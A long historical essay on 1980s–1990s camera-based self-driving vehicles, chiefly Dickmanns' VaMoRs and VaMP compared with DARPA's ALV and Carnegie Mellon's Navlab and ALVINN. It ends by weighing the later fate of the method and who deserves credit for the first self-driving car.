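Adjusting the edge detector could not have solved this, because a black-and-white camera can record a yellow line and a worn white line as the same grey. Such a camera roughly adds up 30% of the red, 59% of the green and 11% of the blue light. Suppose the road has the value 80 in all three colours, a fresh white line 200, and a yellow line 200 in red, 170 in green and 40 in blue. The yellow line then appears as a grey of 165, which is darker than the fresh white line but identical to a white line that traffic has worn down to 165. A colour camera could separate the two by their blue values, which are 40 and 165.

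The prediction could not help much either. If the yellow line shifts 1 m sideways over 50 m, it moves away from the white line by less than 2 cm between images at 80 km/h. Both lines stay close to the expected position for many images, so some windows may follow one line while others follow the other. The white line may even fit better because it continues the road as the model predicts, although it no longer marks the lane.

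According to Dickmanns, the system could not interpret the lane markings and switched itself off. An automatic restart often helped on normal roads, but at roadworks the program detected the same two sets of lines and failed again. The human driver had to steer until the roadworks ended. Switching off was at least safer than following the white line into a closed lane.

Dickmanns concluded that the next system should have at least one colour camera and software that detected its own errors at every level. Each pixel should cover no more than 5 cm of the scene at 250 to 300 m, less than half the width of a normal lane marking. A lens powerful enough for this needs a stabilised platform, and the group also wanted the cameras to make quick glances like those VaMoRs had made at traffic signs.

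### The end of the partnership

UniBwM and Daimler-Benz ended their cooperation in 1996 because they wanted to build different systems. According to Dickmanns, Daimler-Benz planned to develop simple assistance systems with cameras fixed to the car's body. UniBwM wanted a general vision system with movable cameras that could also handle junctions, unmarked roads and gravel.

Dickmanns' argument was mainly economic. A black-and-white camera delivered about 10 million bytes a second, and colour and several focal lengths would multiply that by five. A computer that could handle so much data was too expensive for a single function such as lane keeping, but it might pay if many functions shared it. However, he estimated that the full system needed 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of the day, which would not be available before about 2010. A university could plan that far ahead, as he had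 done in 1977, but a carmaker needed something to sell sooner.

Dickmanns is also the main source for the company's reasons. He names industry's short planning horizon, liability and cost. Independent accounts support him on cost. Fridtjof Stein, a Daimler researcher who had worked on the project, told Billington that in 1994 they had filled a boot with computers and that it "cost a fortune". Reliability also mattered. Carmakers chose radar for distance-keeping cruise control because cameras did not yet recognise vehicles well enough in all light and weather.

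*The evolution of the HD Live Map*, a blog post by the digital map company HERE, reports a harsher judgment from within Daimler. When a manager there later asked his driver-assistance team to design a self-driving car, one member replied that they had done this before, that it had not worked well, and that no one they showed it to had wanted it. The account is anecdotal and does not mention VITA-2, but it refers to Daimler's work in the mid-1990s.

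According to Dickmanns, UniBwM chose the separation so that his group could concentrate on AutoNav, a project with American partners that the two defence ministries had arranged.

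## The American vehicles of the same years

While UniBwM was preparing VaMoRs for its first drives, two American teams were building vehicles that steered by camera. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the eight-wheeled Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) in Denver, and Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh converted a van into Navlab 1. The US defence research agency DARPA paid for both under Strategic Computing, a programme that Leighty and Lane date to October 1983.

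### A scout the Army had not asked for

DARPA wanted Strategic Computing to advance artificial intelligence, image understanding and computer design. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, which draws on a history by Roland and Shiman, reports that the programme also had military applications because DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought he could not sell computing research to Washington without them. He settled on three: an assistant for pilots, a planning system for battles, and the ALV, which would scout battlefields without a crew.

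The Army was the intended customer, but it saw no pressing need for such a vehicle and did not help pay for its early development. DARPA's managers mainly hoped that the ALV would advance vision research. One of them, Clinton Kelly, asked experienced researchers what they could achieve and by when. He found their answers too conservative and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and the two sides compromised.

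Martin Marietta's contract was worth $10.6 million over 42 months, with an option for another 24 months at $6 million. The University of Maryland helped with the vision software.

### Finding the road by colour

The ALV had a colour video camera that could pan and tilt, an inertial navigation system that tracked its position and heading, and a laser scanner for detecting obstacles. The scanner measured distances up to 20 m and produced two range images a second, according to the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002).

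VaMoRs looked for edges in a few small windows. The ALV instead sorted the whole picture into road and non-road, as Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues (1987), in *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle*, explained:

1. The computer subtracts the blue value of each pixel from its red value. The pavement was bluish and the dirt beside it reddish, so pavement gets a low result and dirt a high one.
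2. It samples pixels where it expects the road to be and uses them to set a threshold. Everything below the threshold counts as road.
3. It traces the border of the road area and picks up to ten points on each side.
4. It calculates where these points lie on the ground, assuming that the ground is flat.

One round took just over two seconds. The method suited a road whose edges were marked by a change of material rather than a painted line, but shadows caused errors. If sunlit pavement has a value of 150 in both red and blue, and sunlit dirt has 180 in red and 110 in blue, the differences between red and blue are 0 and 70, and a threshold of 30 separates the two surfaces. In a shadow that lets through 30% of the light, the dirt's values fall to 54 and 33. The difference is then only 21, so the program classifies the dirt as road.

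Dividing the blue value by the pixel's total brightness does not fully solve this, because light from the blue sky changes the colour of shaded areas as well as their brightness. Turk and colleagues found that division worked well in very sunny conditions, but plain subtraction was the most dependable method overall. Dirt on the road, patches of new tarmac and reflections from a low sun also caused problems.

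### Driving on an old picture

The ALV's control loop ran every 40 ms, but its designers estimated that the best vision programs were about a thousand times too slow to keep up. They therefore had the vehicle use its navigation system to follow a path calculated from an earlier picture until the next path was ready.

This limited the speed. Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues (1985), in *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration*, estimated the position error after a distance *D* as

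*E = 0.3 m + 0.02 D*

They allowed an error of 0.5 m, so a path could be at most 10 m long. The path had to last for two processing periods, because the vehicle kept moving while the computer processed one picture and then the next. At 5 km/h, that left 3.6 s for each picture. The 1985 program took 2.4 s, which by the same formula would have allowed about 7.5 km/h.

Higher speeds required either a faster program or a larger permitted error. At 20 km/h and two seconds per picture, the path must be 22 m long, and the estimated error grows to 0.74 m. The ALV had room for that error because it was 3 m wide on a road about 6 m wide.

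Dickmanns' website calls his competitors' methods "quasi-static", meaning that they treated each picture as a separate still. This is only partly fair to the ALV, whose program used the vehicle's motion to predict where the road would appear in the next picture and took its colour samples there. The program also checked each new set of road points against the previous path, but it then either accepted or discarded the new points, while the filter in VaMoRs corrected its estimate a little with every edge.

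The 1985 rule shows the difference. The program multiplied the vision system's confidence, on a scale up to 100, by a factor for how well the new points fitted the old path. If the product was below 50, the program discarded the picture. With a vision confidence of 90, points 0.3 m from the old path scored 73 and were used. Points 0.7 m away scored just under 50, so the program ignored them and the vehicle had to wait at least two more seconds for new information.

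### Plans and results

Lowrie and colleagues published the schedule of demonstrations in 1985. The results below come from Turk and colleagues, the National Research Council and the Good Science Project.

| Planned for | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | 1 km at 5 km/h, at least 75% of it by vision | About 1 km in 1,000 s (3.6 km/h), 85% by vision |
| November 1985 | 5 km at 10 km/h with sharp corners, all by vision | 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h, including a near-hairpin bend (June 1986) |
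| 1986 | 20 km at 20 km/h, with junctions and obstacles | Up to 20 km/h on a clear stretch; drove round obstacles elsewhere (October 1986) |
| 1987 | 10 km across country at 5 km/h | Several kilometres at 3.5 to 5 km/h; finished about 75% of runs (from August 1987) |

In the first demonstration, the vehicle relied on a stored map when it could no longer detect the road with its camera. The team had surveyed the whole track to within 15 cm for this purpose.

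The date of the second demonstration is uncertain. The Good Science Project reports that the ALV passed it on schedule in November 1985, while Turk and colleagues place the second public demonstration in June 1986. Turk helped to build the vision software and wrote within a year of the event, so the June date is more reliable. The ALV may also have passed a test without an audience in November. The Good Science Project's figures also need some care, since it reports that the vehicle had covered 100,000 miles by April 1986, when it was a year and a half old. At 10 km/h, that distance would take almost two years of nonstop driving.

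The ALV roughly reached the planned speeds on roads, but not the planned distances. Its longest reported road run by early 1987 was 4.5 km, less than a quarter of the 20 km planned for 1986. DARPA had originally planned a much higher road speed of 80 km/h by 1990, but the ALV never came close to it, partly because the programme turned to cross-country driving in 1987.

The demonstrations also took time away from research. In one two-month period, the team ran 400 tests to prepare for a single event. One obstacle program worked on the demonstration road but failed in a car park. According to the National Research Council, the cross-country routes avoided any obstacle too small for the ALV to detect, and a human in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h, only two to three times as fast as the ALV.

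### Navlab 1 and its trees

Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's vision research, doubted that a contractor under such pressure would try the newest ideas. In 1985 he decided to pay for a second, smaller vehicle. He told Roland and Shiman that he wanted to see what a university could do "with a lot less money". Carnegie Mellon won the contract. It already had an outdoor test robot called Terregator, but the robot moved slowly and haltingly.

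Navlab 1, built in 1986, was a Chevrolet van with a seat for a safety driver and space for researchers to work while it drove. It carried five racks of equipment, including three Sun workstations. Later it carried the Warp, a parallel computer that could perform 100 million calculations a second. VaMoRs, by comparison, had about a dozen 16-bit processors and a PC.

Carnegie Mellon's programs also found the road by colour. A version that Richard Wallace published in 1986 adapted to changing conditions. Such a program uses the road it has just found to update its stored road colours before the next picture. This helps when the light changes slowly or the pavement gets darker. But if the program mistakes a strip of grass for road, it adds grass to its stored road colours and may mistake more grass for road in the next picture.

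The van's first test roads ran close to trees, and Dickmanns writes that their shadows caused particular difficulty. He is a competitor reporting at second hand, but the ALV team had the same problem with colour. Tree shadows are harder to handle than a single large shadow because they break the road into many bright and dark patches, and a program that uses only one road colour will recognise only some of them as road.

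Navlab 1's speed record in March 1989 was 1.3 m/s (4.7 km/h), about walking pace. It later reached 32 km/h. Carnegie Mellon had fitted it with a reduction gear for slow driving, so its low early speeds were partly intentional.

### ALVINN learns from a driver

The March 1989 record belonged to ALVINN ("Autonomous Land Vehicle in a Neural Network"), a program by the doctoral student Dean Pomerleau. A neural network is a set of simple calculating units joined by adjustable weights. A training procedure uses example inputs paired with correct outputs and changes the weights until the network's own outputs are close to the correct ones, so programmers don't have to define what a road edge is.

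ALVINN had 1,217 inputs, made up of a 30-by-32-pixel image from the camera's blue channel, an 8-by-32-point laser image and one feedback value. These fed 29 intermediate units, which fed 45 output units, each representing one steering angle from sharp left to sharp right. The vehicle used the angle whose unit responded most strongly.

Pomerleau first trained the network on 1,200 artificial road pictures, which took 45 minutes on the Warp. On new artificial pictures, the network chose an angle within two units of the correct one 90% of the time. On the real van, it followed a 400 m path through woods at 0.5 m/s in sun, rain and snow. It performed about as well as the programs that found the road by colour.

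In June 1989 Pomerleau found that the network could also learn while a person drove the van. But a good driver stays near the middle of the road, which gave the network no examples of how to steer back after the van had strayed. He therefore turned each real picture into eleven examples by shifting it sideways by several amounts, as if the van had been further left or right, and changing the steering angle to match.

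If the shift corresponds to half a metre, for example, and the van should be back on its line 20 m ahead, it must follow an arc with a curvature of 2 × 0.5 / 20² = 0.0025 per metre, or a radius of 400 m. The program adds this curvature to the one the human driver was steering. With the extra examples, about ten minutes of driving and 100 pictures were enough to train the network for a new road.

This removed much of the hand tuning that the ALV's software had needed, but ALVINN had to learn different kinds of road separately. It also did not estimate the van's position or speed, so it had no equations for steering through a gap in the markings.

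At 0.75 s per picture, the van moved about a metre between pictures at its record speed, and would have moved 17 m at 80 km/h. ALVINN needed faster hardware to drive that fast, and by 1991 it had exceeded 80 km/h, according to the National Research Council. By then Carnegie Mellon had a faster vehicle, Navlab 2, based on an Army Humvee.

In *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*, Dickmanns later pointed out that neural networks used about 1,000 pixels per picture, compared with 80,000 for his own method, and controlled either steering or speed but not both. The limited control is the stronger criticism. Using few pixels is hardly a fault if the vehicle stays on the road, and much of VaMoRs' own speed in 1987 came from ignoring most of the picture.

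### Across the United States in 1995

In July 1995, Navlab 5, a Pontiac minivan, drove 2,850 miles (about 4,590 km) from Pittsburgh to San Diego on a trip called "No Hands Across America". *Todd Jochem on the evolution of autonomous vehicles* (Lindahl, 2026) reports that a program called RALPH ("Rapidly Adapting Lateral Position Handler") steered for more than 98% of the way. Humans steered the rest, at most 57 miles (92 km).

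The people on board worked the throttle and brakes throughout, so they had to watch the traffic and keep a distance from the car in front. On its Odense drive later that year, VaMP covered less than half as much distance under automatic control, and its automatic share was lower, at about 95%. But its computer also controlled the speed and reacted to other vehicles, so the two percentages measure different tasks. Navlab 5 is good evidence that a computer could steer reliably on many kinds of American highway, but not that it could have driven across the country.

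### The three vehicles side by side

The table compares the ALV and VaMoRs at their fastest in 1986 and 1987 with Navlab 1 under ALVINN in early 1989.

| | ALV | Navlab 1 | VaMoRs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Paved test track, dirt shoulders, some sharp bends | Narrow path through trees | Empty autobahn, most markings in place |
| Sensors | Colour camera, laser scanner, inertial navigation | Colour camera, laser scanner | Black-and-white camera, speed sensor |
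| Time per picture | Just over 2 s | 0.75 s | 0.08 s |
| Use of earlier pictures | Predicts the road's place; accepts or rejects each new result | One feedback value | Corrects a running estimate of road and motion |
| Automatic control | Steering and speed | Steering | Steering and speed |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 4.7 km/h | 96 km/h |

The vehicles also had different purposes. DARPA wanted a scout that could eventually drive off-road, and used the project to create demand for new kinds of computer. The ALV steered like a tank, by turning the wheels on its two sides at different speeds, which suits rough ground better than a motorway. Dickmanns wanted a practical result on the easiest kind of road that was still useful, with processors he could buy.

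Funding is harder to compare. In addition to funding Martin Marietta's contract, DARPA raised its yearly budget for vision research from $2–3 million to $8–9 million. UniBwM had its ministry grant and two contracts from the German Research Foundation between 1984 and 1991, but Dickmanns gives no amounts. His project was almost certainly much cheaper than the ALV, whose budget also had to cover a specially built vehicle, but nobody has published a figure for the difference.

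### Was VaMoRs ten times as fast?

Dickmanns describes the 1987 autobahn runs as "about an order of magnitude better" than those of any other vehicle guided by machine vision. That overstates the difference in speed. VaMoRs was nearly ten times as fast as the ALV in its June 1986 demonstration, but less than five times as fast as the ALV that October. Volkswagen's Optopilot, by Dickmanns' own account, steered at up to 50 km/h, and the Tsukuba car had reached 30 km/h ten years earlier. VaMoRs was about ten times as fast in only some of the comparisons with American runs, and its lead over Navlab 1 was larger than that.

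Dickmanns also makes the American vehicles look slower than they were. He writes that they all needed "many seconds to minutes" for each picture and that the first road tests took place in 1986. But the ALV drove its first public kilometre in May 1985, taking 2.4 seconds per picture.

Even so, VaMoRs processed images at least 25 times as fast, which it had to do to drive at 96 km/h. At two seconds per image, it would have travelled 53 m between images, well beyond the 30 m of road that Dickmanns had planned for. With an 80 ms cycle, the ALV team's formula gives a limit of 225 km/h, so something other than image processing would have limited the vehicle's speed.

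The short cycle came partly from the method and partly from the road. A colour picture of 512 by 480 pixels contains about 737,000 numbers, while ten of VaMoRs' windows contain about 10,000. The road model made such small windows possible by predicting where the edges would be. *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)* credits the 4-D approach alone for achieving such results with so little computing power. But a small window is useful only if it contains a clear edge, and edges were much clearer on a new autobahn than on a track with dirt washed across it.

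Researchers outside Munich also used prediction. The National Research Council describes a 1971 Stanford doctoral thesis in which Rod Schmidt's cart followed a white line outdoors for about 15 m. The cart predicted where the line would appear next and used only about a tenth of each picture. Dickmanns' group added a physical model of the road and the vehicle, which let the van estimate a bend and steer into it.

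The bends made a large difference to speed. VaMoRs slowed down to keep its lateral acceleration within about 1 m/s². On a hairpin with a radius of 10 m, this limit would have held it to 11 km/h, hardly faster than the ALV. VaMoRs could also drive too fast to stop in time for an obstacle because the autobahn was empty.

The National Research Council attributes much of the Munich system's success to the road. It describes the system as "highly tuned", easily confused by shadows, puddles or dirt on the markings, and helped by the constraints of the autobahn. Dickmanns' reports of the van following its own shadow support the claim that shadows confused it. But the Council also acknowledges that the ALV's road finder had to be tuned by hand for each road, so tuning cannot explain the difference between the two systems. The Council is wrong that the Munich system did not detect obstacles by the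 end of the 1980s, since a Daimler-Benz bus fitted with it stopped for one at Rastatt in 1988.

VaMoRs' speeds on other roads give a rough estimate of how much the road mattered. In 1990 it drove at up to 50 km/h on unsealed roads, and at up to 30 km/h where the shadows of bare branches hid many of the edges. That is 1.5 to 2.5 times the ALV's top speed. Moving to an empty autobahn accounts for another factor of two to three. So the road probably contributed at least as much to the gap of nearly five as everything else together, including the method. The estimate may overstate the method's share, because the van had faster processors in 1990 than in 1987. The ALV was also a heavier vehicle built for rough ground, and its team stopped trying to raise its road speed.

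ALVINN went from walking pace in the woods to more than 80 km/h in about two years. It did so with better hardware and better roads but without equations of motion, so fast steering did not require a physical model. Dickmanns' group had reached such speeds four years earlier, with speed control as well. By Dickmanns' own rule of thumb, processors became six to ten times as fast in those four years. His method let a 1987 van do what other approaches could do only with the computers of the early 1990s, which describes its advantage better than a factor of ten in speed does.

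### Who knew of whom

Dickmanns has always maintained that the German and American work began independently. In his review, he writes that each group thought it was alone until a 1984 NATO workshop in Erice, Sicily, where they learned of each other's work only superficially. In an earlier article, he wrote that this happened "only in 1985". He does not explain the difference. Perhaps a few people met in 1984 and the wider groups took notice a year later.

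The order of events supports the view that the German and American projects began independently, whichever year is right. Dickmanns wrote his work programme in 1980, and Meissner finished his thesis on the pole cart in 1982. Strategic Computing began in 1983, and DARPA was still looking for a company to build the ALV in January 1984. The Americans could build on their own earlier work on outdoor robots and on DARPA's vision research of the 1970s.

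Dickmanns' explanation for why the groups did not know of each other is weaker. He writes that DARPA had kept the ALV secret, while his own 1980 report was internal. But the ALV was secret for a few months at most, before there was much to see. DARPA included it in the plan for Strategic Computing, issued in 1983, and used the vehicle to win support in Washington. *Aviation Week* covered the programme in April 1985, in an article that Dickmanns cites. Lowrie and colleagues described the vehicle's software in detail at a conference that September, and DARPA invited the press to watch some of the vehicle's runs.

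Meissner and Dickmanns published the Munich pole-balancing experiment in English in 1983, in a book on image sequences edited by Thomas Huang. An American vision researcher could have read it before the ALV existed, but would not have seen it as a rival project.

From 1986 on, it is possible to follow who took notice of whom:

- **1985.** Lowrie and colleagues cited only DARPA, Martin Marietta and the University of Maryland.
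- **October 1986.** Dickmanns and Zapp presented their curvature method at a conference on mobile robots in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Teams from Martin Marietta, Maryland and Carnegie Mellon presented papers there too.
- **1987.** Turk and colleagues cited two of their own team's papers from that conference, but not the one from Munich.
- **June 1988.** Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon listed "Chauffeur (Munich Univ.)" among the applications of mobile robots in a set of lecture slides, Hebert (1988), in *Computer Vision for Autonomous Navigation*.
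- **1997.** Dickmanns cited Pomerleau's work on ALVINN and compared it with his own.

The ALV team must have had the chance to learn about the Munich method by October 1986, but did not mention it in 1987, which suggests that the method had not influenced the team. However, Turk and colleagues wrote that they were starting to extrapolate the road beyond the camera's view, using its earlier course and assumptions about its curvature. Dickmanns and Zapp had presented a worked-out version of that idea at the same conference a few months earlier. The ALV team may have taken the idea from them, but it could also have reached it independently, since driving faster on a curving road requires something similar.

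American influence on the European work is easier to show than the reverse, though it concerned money rather than methods. Dickmanns writes that DARPA's programme helped persuade the European carmakers to support computer vision in PROMETHEUS.

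## The fate of the method and the question of credit

In 2024, almost thirty years after VaMP's drive to Odense, Dickmanns wrote that few other developers had adopted the 4-D approach, although his group had presented it at international conferences since 1987. He is right about the complete system, with its stored models of roads, vehicles and manoeuvres, but the part that estimated the road became a common tool in research on lane keeping.

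### The road model in later research

By 2010, the Swedish control engineers Lundquist and Schön considered estimating a road's shape from its lane markings a "rather mature" problem. They wrote in *Joint Ego-Motion and Road Geometry Estimation* that programs often described the road by its curvature at the car, *C0*, and the rate at which curvature changes along the road, *C1*. These programs often predicted how *C0* would change as the car moved at speed *V* with the equation *dC0/dt = V · C1*. VaMoRs had used the same two numbers and equation in 1987.

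Researchers then added radar. A car ahead normally follows the road, so its position shows where the road goes, even where the markings are worn. In a bend with a 500 m radius, a car 60 m ahead in the same lane is 3.6 m to the side. But a car that has moved over one lane on a straight road is 3.75 m to the side, which is nearly the same. So the program still needs the camera's view of the markings to tell a bend from a lane change.

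Lundquist and Schön kept the extended Kalman filter but replaced the clothoid equation. Their model calculates curvature from the car's path rather than from road-building rules. On public roads in Sweden, it gave better estimates than the existing algorithms they tested. By then, the clothoid model was the standard that new proposals had to beat. Gackstatter and colleagues extended it instead of replacing it.

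The method is harder to trace into products because carmakers rarely publish their software. Dickmanns claims only "partial acceptance" at Daimler-Benz after ten years of cooperation. The company's later cruise control, Distronic Plus, follows the car ahead as VITA did in Turin, but it uses radar to measure the distance.

Markus Maurer, a former member of the group and co-author of the 1994 paper on VaMP, worked on driver assistance at Audi and then became a professor in Braunschweig, where he worked on the city car Leonie. Wünsche, another former member, who had compared the two filters on the pole cart, returned to UniBwM as a professor. According to Dickmanns, the researchers there have since concentrated on rough, unstructured surroundings, have added laser range finders to their cameras, and use what he calls the conventional approach.

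### EMS-Vision and the last drives of VaMoRs

AutoNav, the German-American project for which UniBwM had left Daimler-Benz, ran until 2003. Its main American partner was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The vehicles were meant to drive on networks of minor roads with off-road stretches in between, and to avoid ditches as well as obstacles above ground. By then ordinary PCs were fast enough, so the group only had to develop the software. It called the system EMS-Vision, for "expectation-based, multi-focal, saccadic".

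"Expectation-based" refers to the 4-D approach, and "multi-focal" to the use of several focal lengths. VaMoRs had started with one wide-angle and one long-focus camera. The group now combined two wide-angle cameras, which pointed outwards to the left and right, with a standard camera and a high-resolution one. An American partner added a pair of parallel cameras for measuring distance by triangulation. The focal lengths could not differ too much, because the program had to find the same region in two pictures. Dickmanns found a ratio of six or seven a good compromise.

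All these cameras sat on one movable platform. In a braking test with VaMoRs, the platform kept the cameras' tilting to less than a tenth of the van's. If the van's nose dips by half a degree, the cameras tilt by less than 0.05°, and the 7 m error in the distance to an obstacle 40 m away shrinks to about 0.7 m.

The platform could also make saccades, which saved much computing. Dickmanns later calculated that covering the whole surroundings in high resolution would take 32 fixed cameras and about 197 million pixels per video cycle. (He writes "giga-pixels", but his figure of 2,400 by 2,400 pixels per camera gives megapixels.) Two movable "eyes" with four cameras each would need 2.8 million pixels, one seventieth as many. However, each eye sees sharply in only one direction at a time, so the program must first use a coarse image to find what needs a closer look.

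EMS-Vision treated a journey as a list of manoeuvres, such as following a road or turning off it. It stored each manoeuvre as a sequence of control commands, not as a path. A lane change, for example, was a series of constant steering rates, which lasted about eight seconds in one test with VaMP. Feedback corrected the car's deviations during the manoeuvre. Before starting a manoeuvre, the program checked that the sensors, programs and motors it needed were available, and it did so more thoroughly than the earlier systems had.

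Ditches were a new kind of problem for the cameras. With a camera 2 m above the ground and a focal length of 500 pixels, the near and far edges of a ditch 1 m wide and 20 m away are 2.4 rows apart in the image. A box 1 m high at the same distance covers 25 rows. A longer lens increases this separation, and triangulation can show that the ground beyond the near edge is lower than expected.

In 2001 VaMoRs made a left turn on a dirt road, and the German and American researchers published a paper on avoiding obstacles with EMS-Vision and the added pair of cameras. At the final demonstration in 2003, the van drove on a network of minor roads and on hard off-road ground, and it detected and avoided a ditch without prior information about it. Dickmanns links to a video of the drive but gives no speed, number of runs or failure rate. NIST added "4D" to the name of its own control software, although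 Dickmanns says only that NIST adopted the name.

### Waypoints, lasers and maps

In 2002 DARPA announced the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles through the desert. Dickmanns believes that successful demonstrations with the American test vehicles led to the announcement. VaMoRs' final drive cannot have contributed, because it took place a year later.

The rules of the race removed much of the problem that his group had worked on for two decades. A few minutes before the start, each team received the route as a dense list of GPS positions. The vehicle no longer had to find the road in a picture, only avoid obstacles along the route. Laser scanners could do this so well that one vehicle in the 2005 race carried no video cameras. In the 2007 Urban Challenge, the GPS positions were further apart and other vehicles were on the course, but the organizers still provided the route.

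A laser scanner sends out a pulse of light and times the echo. An echo from an obstacle 40 m away returns after 267 billionths of a second, and a timing error of one billionth of a second shifts the result by 15 cm. The program can calculate the distance without identifying the obstacle, measuring its width or finding where it touches the ground, and the scanner also works in the dark. VaMoRs had needed many pictures, a flat road and a steady camera to measure the same distance to within a few metres.

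A detailed map replaced the other half of the method, which was estimating the curvature of the road while driving. VaMoRs had no advance information about where one clothoid joined the next. A car with a map can look up the next bend, so it mainly has to work out its own position by comparing sensor data with stored landmarks.

The races also brought together the people who later built the industry. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team that won in 2005, then co-founded Google's car project, and his competitors Chris Urmson and Anthony Levandowski joined it, ABC7 News reports. The project began in 2009, when about a dozen Google engineers fitted a Toyota Prius with off-the-shelf sensors and a PC, according to the University of Michigan's *Waymo co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov discusses “prescience and patience”* (2025). It later became the company Waymo.

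Dickmanns calls this approach "confirmation-type" vision, because the car confirms what its map already contains. He intended his own "scout-type" vision to cope with roads nobody had surveyed. The distinction is fair, but how much the reliance on a map matters depends on the vehicle's job. A taxi company that serves one city can afford to survey it and keep the map up to date, but an army vehicle or a private car has to go to places that are not on the map.

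### Learned vision against hand-built models

The strongest case against the 4-D approach comes from its failures. VaMoRs followed its shadow in the winter of 1986, and VaMP could not tell yellow lines from white ones in 1995. In both cases the equations of motion were good enough, but the program measured the wrong edge. A better filter would not have helped much, because the wrong edge was close to where the program expected the right one.

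Engineers also had to describe each kind of object and decide which edges would identify it. This was manageable for lane markings and the backs of cars, but too many kinds of things can appear on a road to describe them all. A neural network trained on enough labelled pictures can learn to distinguish a marking from a shadow by colour, texture and surroundings, without anyone writing a rule.

ALVINN, a neural network, had already learned to steer in 1989. Dickmanns writes that such networks did not reach the market at the time, partly because they needed too much computing power, and that faster processors later changed this. In 1977 he had counted on computing power growing, but that growth helped neural networks more than his own method.

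Dickmanns had predicted that computing power would grow tenfold every four to five years. The dozen processors in VaMoRs' vision system executed roughly six million instructions a second. The computer in Mercedes-Benz's newest assistance system performs up to 254 trillion operations a second, according to *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026). The two kinds of operation are not equivalent, but the ratio between the figures is about 42 million over 39 years, or a factor of ten every five years.

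With so much computing power available, Dickmanns' arguments about efficiency carry less weight. The Mercedes has ten cameras, five radar sensors and twelve ultrasonic sensors, so its designers had little need for a movable eye to save pixels. He also objects that neural networks often process several images at once, which requires more data and delays the result. They do require more data, but a program that uses the last four images already has three of them in memory, so it does not have to wait for them. Any delay comes from computing the result, which faster chips reduce.

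Prediction over time is still useful because a single picture does not show how fast another car is moving. Often, a neural network replaces VaMoRs' edge search, and a Kalman filter combines the network's results with radar and tracks each vehicle over time. Other networks instead learn from examples how to use earlier images to interpret the current one. They keep a memory of those earlier images and adjust it for the car's own motion before adding the new one. Mercedes-Benz's announcement describes its system's sensors and computer but not its tracking, so it is unclear how much of the system still relies on equations written by engineers.

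Unlike a network, such equations can carry an estimate across a short gap in the measurements and can be inspected by engineers when something goes wrong. Dickmanns now suggests testing whether EMS-Vision and neural networks could be combined.

### Who built the first self-driving car?

In 2018 Politico published a profile of Dickmanns as the man who had invented self-driving cars. Gizmodo Australia recommended the article but added that it is "always complicated" to say who was first. Dickmanns himself told ABC7 News in 2026 that he was the first to put a self-driving car on the road "in the early 1980s". But his own records show that he bought the van in 1984 and that it first drove itself in the autumn of 1986.

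The answer depends on what a self-driving car has to do:

| Requirement | Earliest known vehicle | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody at the wheel | Radio-controlled car in Dayton, Ohio, 1921 | A person in an army truck behind it steered by radio |
| A car that steers by camera | Tsukuba car, 1977 | Fixed circuits, test track |
| Camera, programmable computers on board, automatic steering and speed | ALV, May 1985 | 3.6 km/h, eight-wheeled test vehicle |
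| The same at motorway speed | VaMoRs, August 1987 | Closed road without traffic |
| The same in public traffic | VaMoRs or VITA, 1992 | Safety driver, who also checked for lane changes |
| Automatic decisions to overtake in traffic | VaMP and VITA-2, 1994 | Safety driver had to approve |
| No driver and no remote control, on public roads | Google's *Firefly*, 2015 | A single ride in Austin, Texas |

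Even the first row depends on the definition used. *The 'Driverless' Car Era Began More Than 90 Years Ago* (Engelking, 2017) starts the history four years later, with another radio-controlled car, the *American Wonder* of 1925. Roos, on History.com, calls the Stanford Research Institute's wheeled robot the first autonomous "vehicle". That robot never left the laboratory for a road, and its computer was in another room.

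The Politico article said that in 1986 VaMoRs became the first vehicle to drive autonomously. The ALV had done so more than a year earlier, using a camera and automatic speed control. Limiting the claim to road vehicles or higher speeds would exclude the ALV, but that is a narrower claim than the article made.

InsideEVs excludes the Tsukuba car because it could only follow the road and did not adapt to other vehicles. By that test, VaMoRs was not autonomous in 1987 either, since it drove on an empty motorway and could not have reacted to another car. Unlike the Japanese car, VaMoRs had programmable computers and controlled its own speed, and it was three times as fast.

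As the last row shows, all of Dickmanns' vehicles differed from a driverless taxi in having a human ready to take over. In Paris in 1994, an engineer sat with his hands on the wheel. "Sometimes, we would take our hands off the wheel," Reinhold Behringer, one of the engineers, told Politico. The 2015 ride had no such backup. The passenger, Steve Mahan, is legally blind, and the car had no steering wheel or pedals, according to *Autonomous Driving Pioneers* (AI Magazine, 2022), which calls the trip the world's first fully autonomous ride on public roads. That is also open to dispute, because a group at the University of Parma had let a car drive part of a 2013 road test with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo announced in November 2017 that it was ready to drop its test drivers in an area near Phoenix.

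Dickmanns' group was the first to drive by camera at motorway speed with both steering and speed under computer control, and very probably the first to do this in public traffic. Saying that he invented the self-driving car overstates this achievement. People who built Google's cars give him generous credit. Thrun called him "the godfather of the self-driving car", though he added that there might be several godparents, and Urmson said he was well ahead of his time. Neither had an obvious reason to flatter a competitor from an older school. Levandowski objected to the question itself and called the work "a team sport".

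### Did Germany throw away its lead?

*Not Tesla or Waymo*, a company blog post by Xpert.Digital, gives the strongest version of the story, in which Germany invented the self-driving car, made a "billion-dollar mistake" and lost the technology to the United States. ABC7 News makes the milder claim that commercial development moved to America because venture capital and government money were more plentiful there.

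Historians describe this research as less of a race between nations. Kröger treats five decades of work in the United States, Japan and Europe as a transnational effort that began long before Silicon Valley took an interest. Esselborn (2020), in *Auto-Mobilities*, complains that companies and journalists usually present self-driving cars as completely new and reduce earlier projects to a "slightly curious backstory". He writes that self-driving cars were "at best a technological fringe issue" until very recently. He also warns against looking for one big leap, since carmakers have automated driving step by step, with cruise control, anti-lock brakes and parking assistants.

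The Germans led in research, since VaMP controlled its own speed in 1995 and Navlab 5 did not. But nobody in Germany had a product to sell. VaMP needed a human at almost every roadworks, and its equipment cost more than the car. Dickmanns did not expect computers fast enough for his next system before about 2010.

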